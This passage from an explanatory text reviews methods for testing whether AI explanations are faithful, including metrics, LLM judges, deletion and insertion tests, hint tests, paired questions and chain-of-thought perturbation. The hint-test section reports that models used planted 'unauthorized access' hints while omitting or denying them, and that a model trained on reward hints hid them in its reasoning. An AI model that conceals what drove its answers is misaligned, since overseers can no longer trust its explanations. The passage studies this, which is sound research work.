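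Overlap is harder to compute for explanations in free text, because two good explanations may share few words. A common solution is to convert each text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues found in *LExT* (2025) that this worked badly on medical explanations. A blank explanation scored 0.31, and a string of gibberish scored 0.88 against an expert's reason for giving opioids to a patient with broken ribs.

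Their remedy multiplies the similarity by a weight:

weight = (medical terms shared with the expert / medical terms in the model's explanation)^0.2

The gibberish contains no medical terms, so its score drops to 0. But a text in which a chatbot introduced itself as an assistant for healthcare professionals still scored 0.753 as an answer to a question about pain control, so a separate relevance check was added. Another weakness is that the weight divides by the number of medical terms in the model's explanation, so an explanation with a single medical term gets full weight if the expert also used that term.

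### Scoring an entailment tree

Dalvi and colleagues score both the structure and the wording of a model's entailment tree against a tree that annotators wrote. To compare the trees part by part, they first pair each intermediate conclusion in the model's tree with the conclusion in the annotators' tree that rests on the most similar set of premises.

If the copper-spoon tree is the reference, a model's tree might differ from it only in the last step, which uses "soup is a liquid" instead of "one end of the copper spoon is in hot soup".

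| Part | What counts as correct | Score in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Premises | The same sentence is a premise in the reference tree. | 2 of 3 match, F1 = 0.67 |
| Steps | The step combines exactly the same inputs as a reference step. | 1 of 2 match, F1 = 0.50 |
| Intermediate conclusions | The sentence is similar enough to its partner in the reference tree. | 1 of 1 matches, F1 = 1.00 |
| Whole tree | Everything above is correct. | 0 |

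To compare intermediate conclusions, they use BLEURT, a program trained to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning, and count two conclusions as matching if they score above 0.28. On 300 pairs that they scored by hand, BLEURT's scores had a correlation of 0.67 with theirs. *Generating Natural Language Proofs with Verifier-Guided Search* (2022) evaluated a later proof generator with the same measures and code.

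A valid tree can get a low score on these measures. If the annotators had joined all three premises about the spoon in a single step, the original two-step copper tree would get 100% for its premises and 0% for its steps. Dalvi and colleagues read 50 trees and judged 58% entirely correct, while the share counted as correct by comparison with the reference trees was only 35.6%. With a sample of 50, the 58% could be off by about 14 points either way, but the automatic score still looks too low.

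A high score shows that the model's explanation matches the one the annotators wrote. The annotators started from the question and its correct answer, chose facts from a list and spent about 20 minutes on each tree. They did not use any model's computation. The position model would score 100% on every measure if it printed the reference tree, so the score doesn't measure how a model chose its answer.

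### A language model as the judge

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so researchers increasingly give the questionnaire to a language model. Whether its answers can replace people's depends on the question and on how researchers measure agreement.

Fleischhauer and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer the same eight questions as their participants. Across these questions and four text-only explanations, the average human and model ratings had a rank correlation of 0.693, where 1 means identical order. The correlation partly reflects differences between the questions. If people and the model both rate every explanation as clear but not very useful, the pooled correlation will be high even if they rate different explanations highest.

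The correlations for single questions do compare explanations, and they ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.894 for how much the explanation would help someone take the right next step. Each rests on only four explanations, so swapping two adjacent explanations in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.8. No single correlation, high or low, is strong evidence. The model's faithfulness ratings were also almost unrelated (−0.127) to the results of a test that removes the features an explanation ranks highest and checks whether the prediction changes.

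*Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) compared three judge models with a user study and found no statistically significant correlation. The highest correlations were about 0.5, with *p*-values just under or at 0.10. Those values correspond to about twelve data points, so the comparison was too small to rule out a moderately good judge. The disagreement among the judges is more informative, because it shows that a researcher's result could depend on which judge they use. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B gave similar ratings of trustworthiness (a correlation of 0.86), but Gemma3-27B's ratings were unrelated to either.

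Fan and colleagues found the closest agreement between a language model's ratings and human ratings. They used the model to rate the quality of explanations before showing them to participants. On 756 explanations, the model and human annotators had a weighted kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and large disagreements count more heavily than small ones. After a manual review, they also removed the explanations that the model rated lowest, so the participants' ratings cover only explanations that the model had already rated well.

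Language models used as judges can shift their ratings in the same direction as people in one condition and in the opposite direction in another. Palta and colleagues gave their rating task to 17 language models. An argument for an incorrect answer raised both people's and models' ratings, though the models' rose about twice as much. An argument for a correct answer raised the models' ratings by 0.25 to 0.42 points on average but lowered people's by 0.26 on one set of questions and 0.44 on the other. A researcher who checked the models only on incorrect answers would have missed this opposite effect. Palta and colleagues suggest that people begin to doubt that an answer is obvious when they see someone argue that it is "plausible".

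Many of these judges are now old, and newer models may do better. Wang and colleagues, for instance, thought GPT-4o and a small Mistral model were not yet ready to replace people. *ACORN* offers a sound way to check any model judge by replacing one randomly chosen human rater with the model and seeing whether agreement within the group falls. This compares the model with a person, which is fairer than comparing it with a perfect score that no person would reach.

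### Whose judgement, and which reference?

Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that plausibility studies pay too little attention to who the raters are. A layperson may find a diagnosis full of technical terms convincing when a doctor would see that the reasoning is flawed. Averaging the two groups' ratings can give a score that represents neither group. For example, if ten patients rate an explanation 6 and ten doctors rate it 2, the mean is 4.

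They cite Fan and colleagues among the studies that rely on human ratings, but that study did record education and whether participants used their own knowledge. The results support the objection. Participants who relied on prior knowledge rated right answers 5.76 on average and wrong ones 4.47, a gap of 1.29 points. The gap was only 0.06 for those who relied on the explanation. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of doctors with patients would be, because participants decided for themselves when they knew enough.

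Fleischhauer and colleagues told GPT-5.4 to rate explanations as a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user, which is cheaper than recruiting people in those roles. The assigned role accounted for roughly 71% of the variation in its simplicity ratings but only 7% in its faithfulness ratings. They did not test whether real managers or end users would differ in the same way, so the roles can't replace a varied group of raters.

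Herrewijnen and colleagues also object that a single reference explanation hides legitimate variation. People can agree that a post is hateful but point to different words, and on subjective tasks there may be no fact about who is right. In the data that Muscato and colleagues used, Krippendorff's alpha for the highlighted words was only 0.49 among three annotators of English posts, and 0.62 between two experts who marked Portuguese comments. Taking a majority vote makes the answer look settled despite such disagreement.

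To extend the earlier example, suppose two annotators mark words 3 to 6, a third marks words 5 to 7, and the model again marks words 5 to 7. The model's token F1 is still 0.57 against the words marked by a majority, but it is 0.75 against all the words that anyone marked and 1.00 against the closest annotator. A soft reference preserves the disagreement by weighting each word by the share of annotators who marked it: 2/3 for words 3 and 4, 1 for words 5 and 6, and 1/3 for word 7.

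Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to record raters' expertise, consider it when assessing the ratings, and accept several valid explanations where the task allows them. In a medical study, for example, doctors and patients would rate separately, and the researchers would publish both sets of ratings. They also want domain experts to validate the measures. This is important because some variation comes from annotators getting tired or misreading things, and with enough references almost any highlight will match somebody's. In the spoon example, an expert could approve both the one-step and the two-step tree as references, which would raise the two-step copper tree's score for its steps from 0% to 100%.

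## Does the explanation name what actually changes the answer?

Tests of faithfulness compare a model's explanation with the model's own behavior, which ratings and reference explanations do not. Researchers change the input, see whether the model's answer changes, and check whether its explanation named what they changed. An input altered for this purpose is called a counterfactual input, such as the copper-spoon question with its options reordered.

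### Three assumptions behind the tests

These tests observe a model's behavior, not its reasoning, so they need assumptions that connect the two. Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed the research up to 2020 and found that it rested on three:

- The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar.
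- The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently of the rest.

Each assumption gives researchers a way to detect unfaithful explanations. If two models always give the same answers but a method explains them differently, then under the model assumption the method is wrong about at least one of them. If a trivial rewording leaves the answer unchanged but produces a quite different explanation, that is evidence against the explanation under the prediction assumption. A heat map can be faithful only if the linearity assumption holds, because scoring each word separately makes sense only if each word contributes separately to the answer.

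None of the three assumptions is strictly true. The two programs that print the Catalan numbers always produce the same output, but they compute it differently. In a film review, the word "not" has little effect on its own but can reverse the meaning of whatever follows it, so its contribution isn't independent of the other words. Jacovi and Goldberg were describing assumptions that researchers already relied on, and they write that they do not necessarily endorse the linearity assumption.

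They also point out that the prediction assumption is better suited to disproving faithfulness than to proving it. One counterexample is enough to disprove it, but proving it would require checking a very large number of inputs, possibly all of them. The same is true of the other tests that alter the input.

### Deleting the highlighted words

If the words in a highlight really mattered most, the model should struggle without them and manage fairly well with nothing else. DeYoung and colleagues turned these two expectations into scores. In the notation of Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, *s*(*x*) is the score, such as a probability, that the model gives to its own answer on input *x*. The answer stays fixed while the input changes:

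comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* without the highlighted words)

sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(only the highlighted words)

Suppose a classifier gives the review "a dull, lifeless sequel" a 0.90 probability of being negative, and the highlight marks "dull" and "lifeless". Without those words the probability falls to 0.35, and with only those words it is 0.80. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. A faithful highlight should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a lower score means the words are closer to being sufficient.

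The same highlight could also be given for the classifier that associates sequels with negative reviews. Deleting the adjectives leaves "a sequel", which might still score 0.88, so comprehensiveness is only 0.02. The adjectives alone might score 0.50, for a sufficiency of 0.40. The highlight would match the annotators' gold labels perfectly, but the deletions show that the adjectives barely affect the classifier's answer.

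Comprehensiveness can even be negative, which means that the model grew more confident after losing the words that supposedly supported its answer.

Both scores depend on how much the highlight covers. A highlight of the entire review has a sufficiency of exactly 0, and deleting it leaves the classifier with nothing to go on, so it would do very well on both scores while explaining nothing. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues therefore took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results. They also scored words at random for comparison. These are their results for one classifier of film reviews:

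| How the words were scored | Agreement with people (AUPRC) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| At random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Gradients measure how sensitive the output is to a tiny change in each word's representation. LIME alters the input many times, records the model's outputs and fits a simple model to them. Attention weights agreed best with people, but LIME did best on both tests of faithfulness. The contrast was sharper on a fact-checking task, where attention's comprehensiveness was 0.037, about the same as random scoring (0.034), while LIME's was 0.212. The test somewhat favors LIME, since both work by altering the input.

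A low comprehensiveness score does not always mean that the model ignored the highlighted words. As with sentences deleted from a chain of thought, the model may get the same information from elsewhere. If either adjective is enough to determine the classifier's answer, deleting "dull" alone changes almost nothing, which violates the linearity assumption. Shanklin and colleagues also cite work showing that the odd fragments left by deletion can distort the scores. They prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

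In some systems, one model selects a few snippets of the text, and a second model answers after reading only those. DeYoung and colleagues consider such highlights faithful by construction and don't report either score for them. This is right about the second model, which can't have used words it never received. But the first model read the whole text, and it may have computed an answer and then selected snippets that support it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that such systems should face the same tests as any other, which seems safer.

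### Adding a word that flips the answer

Deletion is hard to apply to free-text explanations, which often use words that aren't in the input. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) instead insert a word into the input. If the answer changes, the new explanation should mention that word.

In one of their examples, a premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and a model must decide whether it supports the sentence "A tall person in a suit." The model calls the pair neutral, because not all men are tall. When the researchers change the sentence to "A tall person in a blue suit", the model correctly switches to "contradiction", but its new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", leaves out "blue", the only word they added.

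They tested small language models that they had trained to give an answer and an explanation. For each input, they tried words from two sources, a trained editor and a random choice of adjectives and adverbs, with four words at each of four positions. On a set of commonsense questions, the models in one setup changed their answer for 67.45% of the inputs. In 87.54% of those cases, the test found an explanation that didn't mention the inserted word. Multiplying the two gives the headline figure:

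0.6745 × 0.8754 ≈ 0.59

The highest rates on the other two datasets were 37% and 52%. Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading these figures as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. The test covers only answers that an inserted word has changed, and the rate could rise if the researchers tried more words.

An individual failure is more informative but not conclusive either, because the inserted word might change the answer indirectly, by making the model focus on a different part of the input. In the suit example, "blue" could conceivably have changed how the model used "tall", and the odd explanation would then describe the last part of the process accurately. Atanasova and colleagues expect such cases to be rare but did not test this. Even in such cases, an explanation that leaves out the word that caused the change is at least incomplete.

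The check searches the explanation for the inserted word, so it would count a paraphrase as an omission. Atanasova and colleagues read 800 cases and found no paraphrases. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses the same word search on newer language models, which probably paraphrase more. An explanation can also pass without saying why the answer changed, because one that repeats the whole input will always contain the inserted word.

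Atanasova and colleagues also devised a version of the sufficiency test for free-text explanations, which builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation. One model judged a pair of sentences neutral and explained, "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." Given "People are talking" and "They are having a chat" as a new pair, it answered that the first entails the second, so its stated reason did not lead it to its original answer. On a task about which of two sentences defies common sense, between 23% and 40% of explanations failed in this way, depending on the setup.

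### Planting a hint

Chains of thought can be thousands of words long, and inserting a single adjective rarely changes a capable model's answer. Researchers therefore insert a cue to the answer, which is more likely to influence the model.

The early work is now mainly of historical interest. Barez and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the multiple-choice options in a prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. Much like the position model, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose the option in that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. Barez and colleagues report that the explanations never mentioned the order and gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

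Later tests mostly state the hint in words. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the procedure clearly:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is then

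rate = switched answers that acknowledge the hint / all switched answers

If a model switches to the hinted option on 20 of 100 questions and acknowledges the hint in 8 of those 20, the rate is 8/20 = 40%. This rate excludes the 80 questions on which the model didn't switch, so it doesn't mean that 60% of the model's explanations are unfaithful.

Some switches happen by chance, because a model may answer differently when asked twice. Suppose each question has four options and the model also switches to each of the two remaining options on 4 questions. Then about 4 of the 20 switches to the hinted option probably happened by chance too. Excluding them gives 8/16 = 50%. Young's rates do not include such a correction.

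#### The 2025 results

The best-known hint test is by Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In 2025 they tested two reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Some hints were fairly innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one option. Others were more troubling, such as a message that said the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, gave the answer, and left the model to decide whether to use it.

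On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. For the troubling kind of hint, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek-R1. Chains of thought that omitted the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so the models weren't leaving it out to be brief. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models denied seeing any hint in the question while using it to answer.

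The researchers then trained a model in settings that rewarded it for choosing the wrong option the hint indicated. It learned to choose that option more than 99% of the time, but in most of the settings it mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of its chains of thought. This is stronger evidence than the 25% figure, because a model that chooses the hinted wrong answer nearly every time isn't doing so by luck or by working the answer out independently.

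Anthropic acknowledges that the study used multiple-choice quizzes, which aren't much like real work, and that the questions were easy enough for the models to answer without writing out their reasoning. On a harder task, a model might be unable to use a hint without writing about it.

#### The 2026 results

Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. Excluding one kind that only reordered the options, the hints changed 10,276 answers, and a judge model found an acknowledgement of the hint in 7,161 of them (69.7%). Rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference to the rate, which was 56.3% for one model with 32 billion parameters and 81.0% for another.

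The kind of hint made a large difference:

| What the hint told the model | Share of switched answers that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation. | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer. | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer. | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer. | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorized access. | 79.4% |

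The models were most likely to mention a hint that looked like cheating and least likely to mention social pressure. In the Anthropic study, however, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint that looked like cheating only 19% of the time. The wording may explain the difference, because Young's hint explicitly told the model to use the information and Anthropic's did not.

DeepSeek-R1's overall rate rose from 39% to 74.8% between the two studies, but this doesn't show that the model became more faithful. Young gives three likely reasons for the gap: the new hints were more explicit, the provider may have updated the model, and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. Because several things differed at once, these figures don't show how much each contributed. The judging procedure alone can change the rate considerably. When Young searched for key phrases first and used a panel of judges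 for the rest, the overall rate was 82.6% instead of 69.7%. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young argues that a single rate is therefore not an objective property of a model.

Which text the judge reads also matters. A rough keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers that leave out most of the working would produce the same gap. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer learns much less about the hint.

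Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 worked on 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. Part of this difference may come from the test, because a model given a helpful hint may still solve the puzzle properly, and then there is less reason for its chain of thought to mention the hint. When a model gives the same wrong answer as a misleading hint, the hint is more likely to be the cause, so tests with misleading hints give clearer evidence. Even for these tests, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) cautions that failing to mention the hint does not by itself prove that an explanation is unfaithful.

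### Asking the question both ways round

Experiments with planted hints don't show whether models omit anything important when nobody is trying to mislead them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) investigated this with pairs of ordinary questions, such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?" The model answers each question separately, and it contradicts itself if it says "yes" to both or "no" to both.

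Gemini 2.5 Flash did this with the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, its reasoning placed India in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and it answered "no". When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it should have answered "yes" for the same reason. Instead, its reasoning was that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and it answered "no" again. Over 200 attempts at each question, it answered "no" to the first 99% of the time and to the second 63%.

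Each argument looks passable by itself, and the problem is visible only when you compare them. Something about the wording made the model more likely to answer "no", and the model left this out of both explanations.

A model can also contradict itself through simple error, so Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions. They collected ten answers to each question. First, the share of correct answers had to differ by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions, such as nine out of ten on one and three out of ten on the other. Second, the model had to lean toward "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points across all questions of the same type, such as all those about which place is farther south. Third, its errors on the pair had to go in the same direction as that lean. The river example meets the first condition easily, with 99% correct on one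 question and at most 37% on the other.

They tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs, 13.49%, followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku at 7.42%. Reasoning models had much lower rates, with DeepSeek-R1 at 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on at 0.04% (two pairs). All of these models are now old. GPT-4o-mini's rate barely changed when the researchers varied the sampling temperature, and a stronger judge model agreed with the original one on 99.3% of the responses it rechecked.

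The lowest rates need more caution. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that about 2% of the pairs are still ambiguous, meaning that the same answer to both questions might not be a contradiction. That is about 97 pairs, far more than the 18 or so behind DeepSeek-R1's figure, so ambiguity could explain all of those, though it can't explain a rate of 13%. Earlier versions of the dataset, which had more ambiguous questions, produced rates from 3.2% to 19.6%.

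Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 0.04% may be too low for a different reason. That version had a small thinking budget, and for 27.1% of the questions it declined to give a clear answer at least once in ten attempts, which left fewer answers that could contradict each other. With a much larger budget, it declined less often, sometimes made up reasons for an answer, and had a slightly higher rate of unfaithful pairs.

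Arcuschin and colleagues call the pattern implicit post-hoc rationalization, because the model seems to lean toward an answer and then find reasons for it. They acknowledge that the wording might instead affect which facts the model recalls, and that those facts might then determine the answer. If a model recalls a film's release date as 1994 for one question and 1996 for the other, each explanation could accurately report the date the model used. The explanations would still omit the effect of the wording, but they wouldn't be rationalizations.

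Some of the pairs do not fit this alternative. Among models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, a median of 18% of those pairs used the same facts but a different argument, as in the river example. A median of 52% involved only inconsistent facts. The researchers suspect motivated selection in these pairs because the model used the correct value for one question and a wrong one for the other. These pairs are weaker evidence, since any contradictory pair needs an error in one of its two answers. The researchers also found traces of the lean inside the models before the reasoning began, evidence they call preliminary.

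The paired test is more realistic than a hint test because it finds omissions that no researcher planted. It is also less specific than a hint test, which tells the researcher what the explanation left out. The researcher learns only that the two explanations can't both reflect one stable way of reasoning, not which of them is unfaithful or exactly what each omitted.

### What a passed test leaves open

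Tests that alter the input check one possible cause at a time, so they can't establish that an explanation is complete, meaning that it discloses every critical cause. An explanation may disclose that the model followed the professor's suggestion but omit that it also favored the first option.

Testing more causes helps, but slowly. If a model acknowledged all of 60 randomly chosen hints that changed its answer, the true rate of omission could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence. That limit applies only to hints like the ones tested and does not cover the wording of the question, the order of the options or anything else the researchers did not vary.

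These tests are also badly suited to finding some omissions, such as the lookup that Claude 3.5 Haiku left out of its account of how it added 36 and 59. Changing 36 to 37 changes the answer to 96 whether the model uses the lookup or the schoolbook method, so the new answer can't show which one it used. Arcuschin and colleagues describe consistent behavior as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to match the model's internal computation. They conclude that a chain of thought is often more useful for discounting an unreliable answer than for certifying a correct one.

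## Does the answer depend on the reasoning that is written down?

When a model writes its reasoning before its answer, researchers can change the reasoning while keeping the question the same. If the answer stays the same however they change the reasoning, the written reasoning probably had little effect on it.

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) devised four tests of this kind. They ran the tests on a 175-billion-parameter model, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collecting 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences. Each test was meant to rule out one way a chain could be unfaithful, and the researchers did not treat any of the tests as proof of faithfulness.

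### Cutting, corrupting and rewording the text

In the early-answering test, the researchers cut the chain after each sentence and have the model answer immediately. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after all four, the last three sentences did not change its answer.

They plot how often the early answer matches the final one against how much of the chain the model has seen. The score is the area over this curve:

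area over the curve = 1 − area under the curve

Suppose the answers match 40% of the time with no reasoning, then 50%, 60%, 90% and 100% as each of four sentences is added. With straight lines between the points, the area under the curve is 0.675 and the score is 0.325. A model that never changes its answer scores 0. For each set of questions, Lanham and colleagues averaged the scores for chains of different lengths, giving more common lengths more weight.

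The second test, added mistakes, uses the same score. Another model rewrites one sentence so that it contains an error, and the original model writes the rest of the chain and answers. These are the results for five of the eight sets:

| Questions | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
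| Logic (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Completing a passage (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| Grade-school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time in algebra, but less than 10% of the time in the science sets. On the logic questions, the chain raised accuracy by only one point, yet it changed the answer more often than in any set except algebra.

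In one algebra problem, an inserted mistake changed the model's answer. The problem describes an imaginary country where 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population owns at least four. When the inserted sentence said 20% instead of 24%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The correct answer, 7.2%, is slightly closer to 6%, and if the model had chosen it, the test would have recorded no effect. The test also records no effect when a model notices the mistake and corrects it, even though the model must have used the sentence to do that. And Lanham and colleagues report plausible mistakes in only about 80% of the rewritten sentences. All three problems make the written reasoning look less important than it was.

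The filler test checks whether a chain helps only by giving the model more computation before it answers, whatever the words are. Lanham and colleagues replaced whole chains with strings of dots, some as long as the longest chain for that question. Accuracy did not improve, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit. This doesn't rule out that a model does unstated work while it writes real sentences, because long strings of dots are probably unlike the text it learned from.

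*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses a newer version of the filler test, which replaces the chain with a single "..." and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. This is close to early answering with none of the chain's sentences included. The original filler test measured accuracy instead.

The paraphrase test checks whether the model hides useful information in its choice of words or punctuation. A second model, which hasn't seen the question, rewords the beginning of the chain, and the original model continues from there. The researchers didn't reword whole chains, because the last sentences almost always state the answer. Accuracy barely changed for most sets of questions, so information hidden in the wording probably wasn't responsible for the gains.

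Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by checking how often a model's answer changed when it wrote out its reasoning first. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. On addition problems, answers also changed less often when the sums were easier. The researchers described the larger models as less faithful, but the simplest reading is that larger models could already answer more of the questions directly. These models are old, and we can learn little about current ones from the exact numbers, though the pattern has held up better.

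### Why the reasoning has to come first

A language model generates text from left to right, and each word depends only on the words before it. An explanation written after the answer therefore can't have affected it, and changing that explanation will never change the answer. If the position model answers "yes" and then prints either the copper tree or the accurate explanation about the first option, the explanation scores 0 in both cases. So the four tests can't be used on predict-then-explain systems, or on a model's reply when a user asks how it got its answer.

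Even when the reasoning comes before the answer, a score of 0 is hard to interpret, because the model may have the deleted information from elsewhere. If both spoon models write the copper tree before answering and a researcher deletes it, both may still answer "yes", the position model because it never used the tree and the premise model because it learned in training that metals conduct heat. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning can be faithful even if the answer was settled before the model wrote the reasoning.

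### Making the model forget a step

One way to tell the two spoon models apart is to remove "metals conduct heat" from the model itself as well as from the text. The premise model should then have no basis for answering "yes", while the position model's answer should not change.

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, developed a test based on this principle. They first have the model answer each question with and without a chain of thought, and keep the questions on which the two answers agree. Then they split the chain into sentences and, for each sentence, train a separate copy of the model to assign lower probabilities to that sentence's content words. The training changes only one set of weights in each layer, where earlier research suggests that models store facts. Finally, the altered copy answers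 the question without a chain of thought, so that written reasoning cannot supply the missing fact.

If *p* is the probability that the original model gives its answer, and *p*ᵢ is the probability after it has unlearned sentence *i*, the importance of that sentence is

importance of sentence *i* = *p* − *p*ᵢ

The chain as a whole counts as faithful if unlearning any one sentence changes the answer.

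Tutek and colleagues tested four small models on four sets of questions. Unlearning changed the answer for between 22% and 71% of the chains, depending on the model and questions. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, unlearning changed the answer more often than a version of the added-mistakes test did. For example, on a set of science questions, Llama-3-8B changed its answer for 40% of chains after unlearning but only 16% after an inserted mistake. Tests that alter only the text can therefore miss cases in which the model uses the stated facts but does not need to read them.

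Unlearning a sentence could also change the answer by damaging the model. Tutek and colleagues tested this by asking each altered model 20 other questions from the same set, and on average between 95% and 99.5% of the answers stayed the same. But a chain has about five sentences, and it counts as faithful if unlearning any one of them changes the answer. If the chance of an accidental change is 4.3% per sentence, as it was for Llama-3-8B on one set, the chance of at least one in five is 1 − 0.957⁵ ≈ 20%. The reported rate of faithful chains there was 31%, so accidents might account for much of it. For Phi-3 on the science questions, the same calculation gives about 2.5%, far below the reported 39%.

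The calculation is rough, partly because some of the 20 questions may have needed the unlearned fact. Tutek and colleagues treat their rates as a lower bound on faithfulness, because an unchanged answer may mean that the unlearning failed or that the model could reach the answer another way. Missing those cases does lower the rates, but accidental changes to answers raise them.

They also had people rate how strongly individual steps supported the model's answer. The ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the importance scores, which fits the earlier finding that readers are poor at telling which sentences influenced later ones. Excluding steps whose removal made the original answer more likely raised the correlation to 0.27.

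Unlearning works best for facts, and Tutek and colleagues avoided arithmetic because it is harder to erase. The method covers only questions that the model answers the same way with or without a written chain. It can show that the model relies on the facts in its chain, but not that the model relies on writing them down.

### Easy questions and hard ones

When a model needs its written reasoning, an error in that reasoning should be more likely to make the answer wrong. Jia and Mu (2026) tested this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* by changing one step in a correct chain of reasoning, removing everything after it and forcing the model to continue from there. The model might ignore the error, correct it explicitly, or follow it to a wrong answer.

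Gemma-2-9B, a small model, produced 21,238 such continuations. The error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school math problems, 22.3% on exam questions and 40.9% on a collection of harder reasoning tasks. The model's ordinary accuracy on these sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so it depended more on the written reasoning where it was less capable.

These sets also differed in the kinds of error that Jia and Mu inserted. They therefore ran the missing combinations:

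| Inserted error | School math problems | Harder multistep arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong number | 3.9% went wrong | 64.5% went wrong |
| A wrong statement | 6.5% went wrong | 18.6% went wrong |

Difficulty made a large difference for both kinds of error. The size of a numerical error hardly mattered, changing the rate by at most four percentage points. A regression on all the data attributed 98.8% of the variation it explained to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of error. But the kind of error looks more important in the table, where a wrong number on the harder arithmetic was more than three times as likely as a wrong statement to lead to a wrong answer, presumably because the model used it directly in the next calculation.

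The clearest comparison is probably among the exam questions, which all had four options and received the same kinds of error. The error rate on these questions ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts.

The figures for the hardest set are probably too high. Two people read a random sample of continuations and found that the error had led to the wrong answer in 24% of those from the reasoning tasks, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. They found 15% for exam questions and 0% for school math, so the ranking was the same but the gap was smaller. The split between ignoring an error and correcting it was much less reliable, since rewording the judge model's instructions changed the share counted as ignoring from 4% to 89%.

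Llama-3.1-8B showed the same broad pattern with higher rates of error. A small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was much less affected by the errors, with only 2.7% of its exam answers and 16.8% of its reasoning-task answers going wrong. Its rates also didn't rise steadily with difficulty. Training a model to check its work can evidently weaken the link between difficulty and dependence. Jia and Mu didn't test any model with 70 billion parameters or more, and today's best models may behave differently.

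Still, the result helps explain the older finding about model size. A question that is easy for a large model can be hard for a small one, so the small model needs its written steps more. A test on easy questions may therefore provide very little evidence about how the same model uses its written steps on hard ones.

### Detours and hidden dependence

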